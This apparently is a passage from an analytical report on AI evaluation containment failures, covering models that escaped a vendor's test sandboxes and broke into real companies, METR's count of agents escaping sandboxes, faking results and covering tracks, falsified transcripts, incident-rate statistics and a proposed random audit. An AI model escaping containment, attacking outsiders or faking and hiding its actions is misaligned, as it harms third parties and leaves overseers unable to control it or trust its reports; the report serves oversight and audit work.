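According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. This is a problem for any review that relies mainly on transcripts, including Anthropic's searches and probably METR's review. Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in the four incidents, which makes the problem less pressing there. Still, a network log the model cannot reach would be better evidence than the transcript alone.

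The investigators' independence was also limited. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News reports that AI companies give it access and tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for research and engineering. This support can be large enough that in March 2026 thieves with a stolen key used about $600,000 worth of credits that a model developer had given METR for free. A lab that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back, so METR could lose access and credits by publishing criticism. None of this shows that METR softened its conclusions.

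#### A review of four labs at once

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR studied the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies also shared information they had not published. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR recorded 44 cases of agents knowingly doing something their users did not want, including sandbox escapes, faked results and attempts to cover tracks.

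These 44 incidents do not count as failures at evaluators, because the report covered agents that companies use internally. Models from at least two of the same four labs broke into real companies from Irregular's network before the report came out, or around the same time. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular discovered the open connection until July, so METR could not have learned of it by asking them. Outside reviewers who rely on a company's records will usually miss what the company missed, unless they run their own tests.

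METR now wants labs to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. It says those researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. To investigate a failure at a vendor, they would also need the vendor's network settings and logs.

#### Checks on the evaluators themselves

METR has had at least one outside check of its security, a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor assesses whether an organisation's security controls are well designed on a given date. Type II also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. METR also lists strong network isolation among its security principles. Most evaluators publicly report less, but METR describes the certification in the context of protecting sensitive data, not keeping models inside tests.

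The theft in March shows what such a check can leave out. A METR researcher had put an app on a personal cloud machine, and a flaw in the app silently turned off its login requirement. Attackers found the key there and used it for three weeks. METR did not notice the extra use because its evaluations normally consume many tokens and produce many odd errors.

No outside reviewer has published a comparable check of Irregular's assurances. In early August Irregular said there were no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A week later it wrote that its audit was still under way. It may well have closed the connection by then, as it says.

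The US Federal Trade Commission and the Senate can demand company documents, and the European Commission can require information from providers of general-purpose models. But if they ask only the labs, they will not get records that only the vendors hold.

### What the published rates measure

In its first review, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. This is how often models did harm in the runs Anthropic reviewed, and it doesn't show how often the network was open.

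A run could be harmful only if the environment was open and the model used the opening to attack someone. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because it believed that Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but it has not said how many had an open connection. The six harmful runs therefore don't establish how often Claude attacked someone when it had a connection.

| If this share of the runs had an open connection | Open runs | Harmful runs among the open ones |
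|---|---|---|
| 100% | 141,006 | 1 in 23,501 |
| 10% | 14,101 | 1 in 2,350 |
| 1% | 1,410 | 1 in 235 |

Containment failed everywhere in the top row, but the models rarely exploited the failures. It mostly held in the bottom row, but an open connection there was 100 times as likely to lead to harm. A vendor would respond differently to each case, and the published rate doesn't show which one occurred.

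Six events are also too few for a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval would be about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 if the runs were independent, but they were not, because Claude Opus 4.7 produced four of the six events by attacking the same company in the same challenge. Counting incidents instead gives three in 141,006, or 1 in 47,000.

The fourth incident does not fit into this calculation because its transcript was not among the 141,006, so dividing all seven harmful runs by that number would mix two sets of transcripts. Dividing seven by the roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's second search gives about 1 in 69 million. That is a worse measure because the search included training records and many tests unrelated to hacking, and a lab's models would look safer simply because it searched more broadly.

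#### Irregular's figure

Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500 is below Irregular's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so it is compatible with that ceiling. It does not confirm it, because Irregular's figure covers several labs' models in one vendor's tests, while Anthropic's covers its own models in the runs it selected. Irregular also does not define an advanced simulation or say whether four attacks on the same company count as one incident or four.

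By mid-August, Irregular knew of at least nine harmful runs: Anthropic's six and at least one each from OpenAI, Meta and Google. If it counted each run as an incident, its claimed rate of below 1 in 10,000 would require more than 90,000 advanced simulations. That total is plausible for a company that runs thousands before a single release, and someone with access to its records could check it.

A low rate per run can still mean frequent incidents. Suppose a vendor runs 5,000 simulations before each release and 1 in 10,000 causes an incident. Over ten releases, the vendor should expect five incidents. If the runs are independent, the chance of having none is less than 1% (0.9999^50,000).

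### What a random audit could establish

An auditor could estimate how many environments are open by choosing some environments at random and trying to connect to the outside from each. This would work even if no model had ever used an opening, and it would not require anyone to judge a model's intentions.

Suppose a share *p* of a vendor's environments is open and an auditor picks *n* environments independently. The chance that all *n* are closed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 5% are open, an auditor who checks 60 has a 4.6% chance of finding no open ones. A clean result from 60 checks therefore puts the upper 95% confidence limit for the share of open environments at about 5%.

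| Environments checked, all closed | Upper 95% limit for the share that is open |
|---|---|
| 29 | About 10% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 299 | About 1% |

If the auditor finds one open environment among the 60, the limit rises to about 8%. That would still be useful, and the vendor would also have a specific environment to fix.

Sixty checks would be enough to show that most environments are closed, but not that open ones are rare. If 5% were open and each environment had the same number of runs, 250 of the 5,000 simulations before a release could still reach the internet. The checks therefore give little assurance when a single run can lead to a break-in at a company. A connection test by the vendor before every run would protect far better, and the audit would show whether that test was working.

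The calculation depends on the sample. The auditor needs a complete list of environments, which the vendor would normally supply. A vendor that has forgotten an old test server will leave it off the list. The checks should also be unannounced, or the vendor may clean up its environments first.

Shared faults are harder to deal with. If one script builds every machine, the same mistake can open all of them, and an auditor learns little more from checking 60 machines than from checking one. The auditor should sample across scenarios, build versions and dates. To learn about evaluators in general, someone would have to sample several evaluators too, because finding 60 clean environments at Irregular would provide no evidence about UK AISI or METR.

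The auditor's connection test can also miss openings. If it detects only half of them, perhaps because it tries web requests but not name lookups, the limit from 60 clean results is almost 10% instead of 5%.

Even so, an audit would cost little compared with Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, and would answer a question the search could not. If several labs shared the cost, each would learn how well their shared vendor isolates its tests without seeing the others' models or results.

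### Why candid labs look worse

A containment failure becomes part of a lab's public record only if someone detects it, recognises it as a failure and publishes it. Suppose two labs each have ten failures. The first searches all its transcripts, finds nine and publishes them. The second reviews a tenth of its transcripts, finds one, decides it did no damage and publishes nothing. A newspaper comparing them would count nine failures at the first lab and none at the second, although both had ten.

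Something similar probably affects the comparison between the four labs in the Irregular cases. Anthropic has published the most detail and has the longest list of failures. The longer list may reflect candour, but Anthropic may also have run more tests at Irregular than the other labs did. Outsiders cannot separate the two explanations without knowing how many tests each lab ran.

Victims can also reveal failures, but this skews the public record in another way. Hugging Face's security team detected the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI disclosed it, according to ComplexDiscovery. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. Failures are therefore more likely to stay hidden when they affect small companies with weak security, which are the easiest for models to attack, than when they affect well-defended ones.

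The public accounts of the Irregular failures do not name models from Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI, or from Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. This does not show that these labs had no failures. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. If that was still true in 2026, none of its unreleased models could have escaped during a vendor's tests. Other labs may have used different vendors, contained their tests well, never looked for failures, or found some and kept them private.

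In July Anthropic urged other labs to carry out reviews like its own. Labs that find nothing should publish that too, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether they searched. METR reported finding nothing in the initial scan of its own evaluations, but it did not say how many runs it had scanned or how many of them could have reached the internet, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is.
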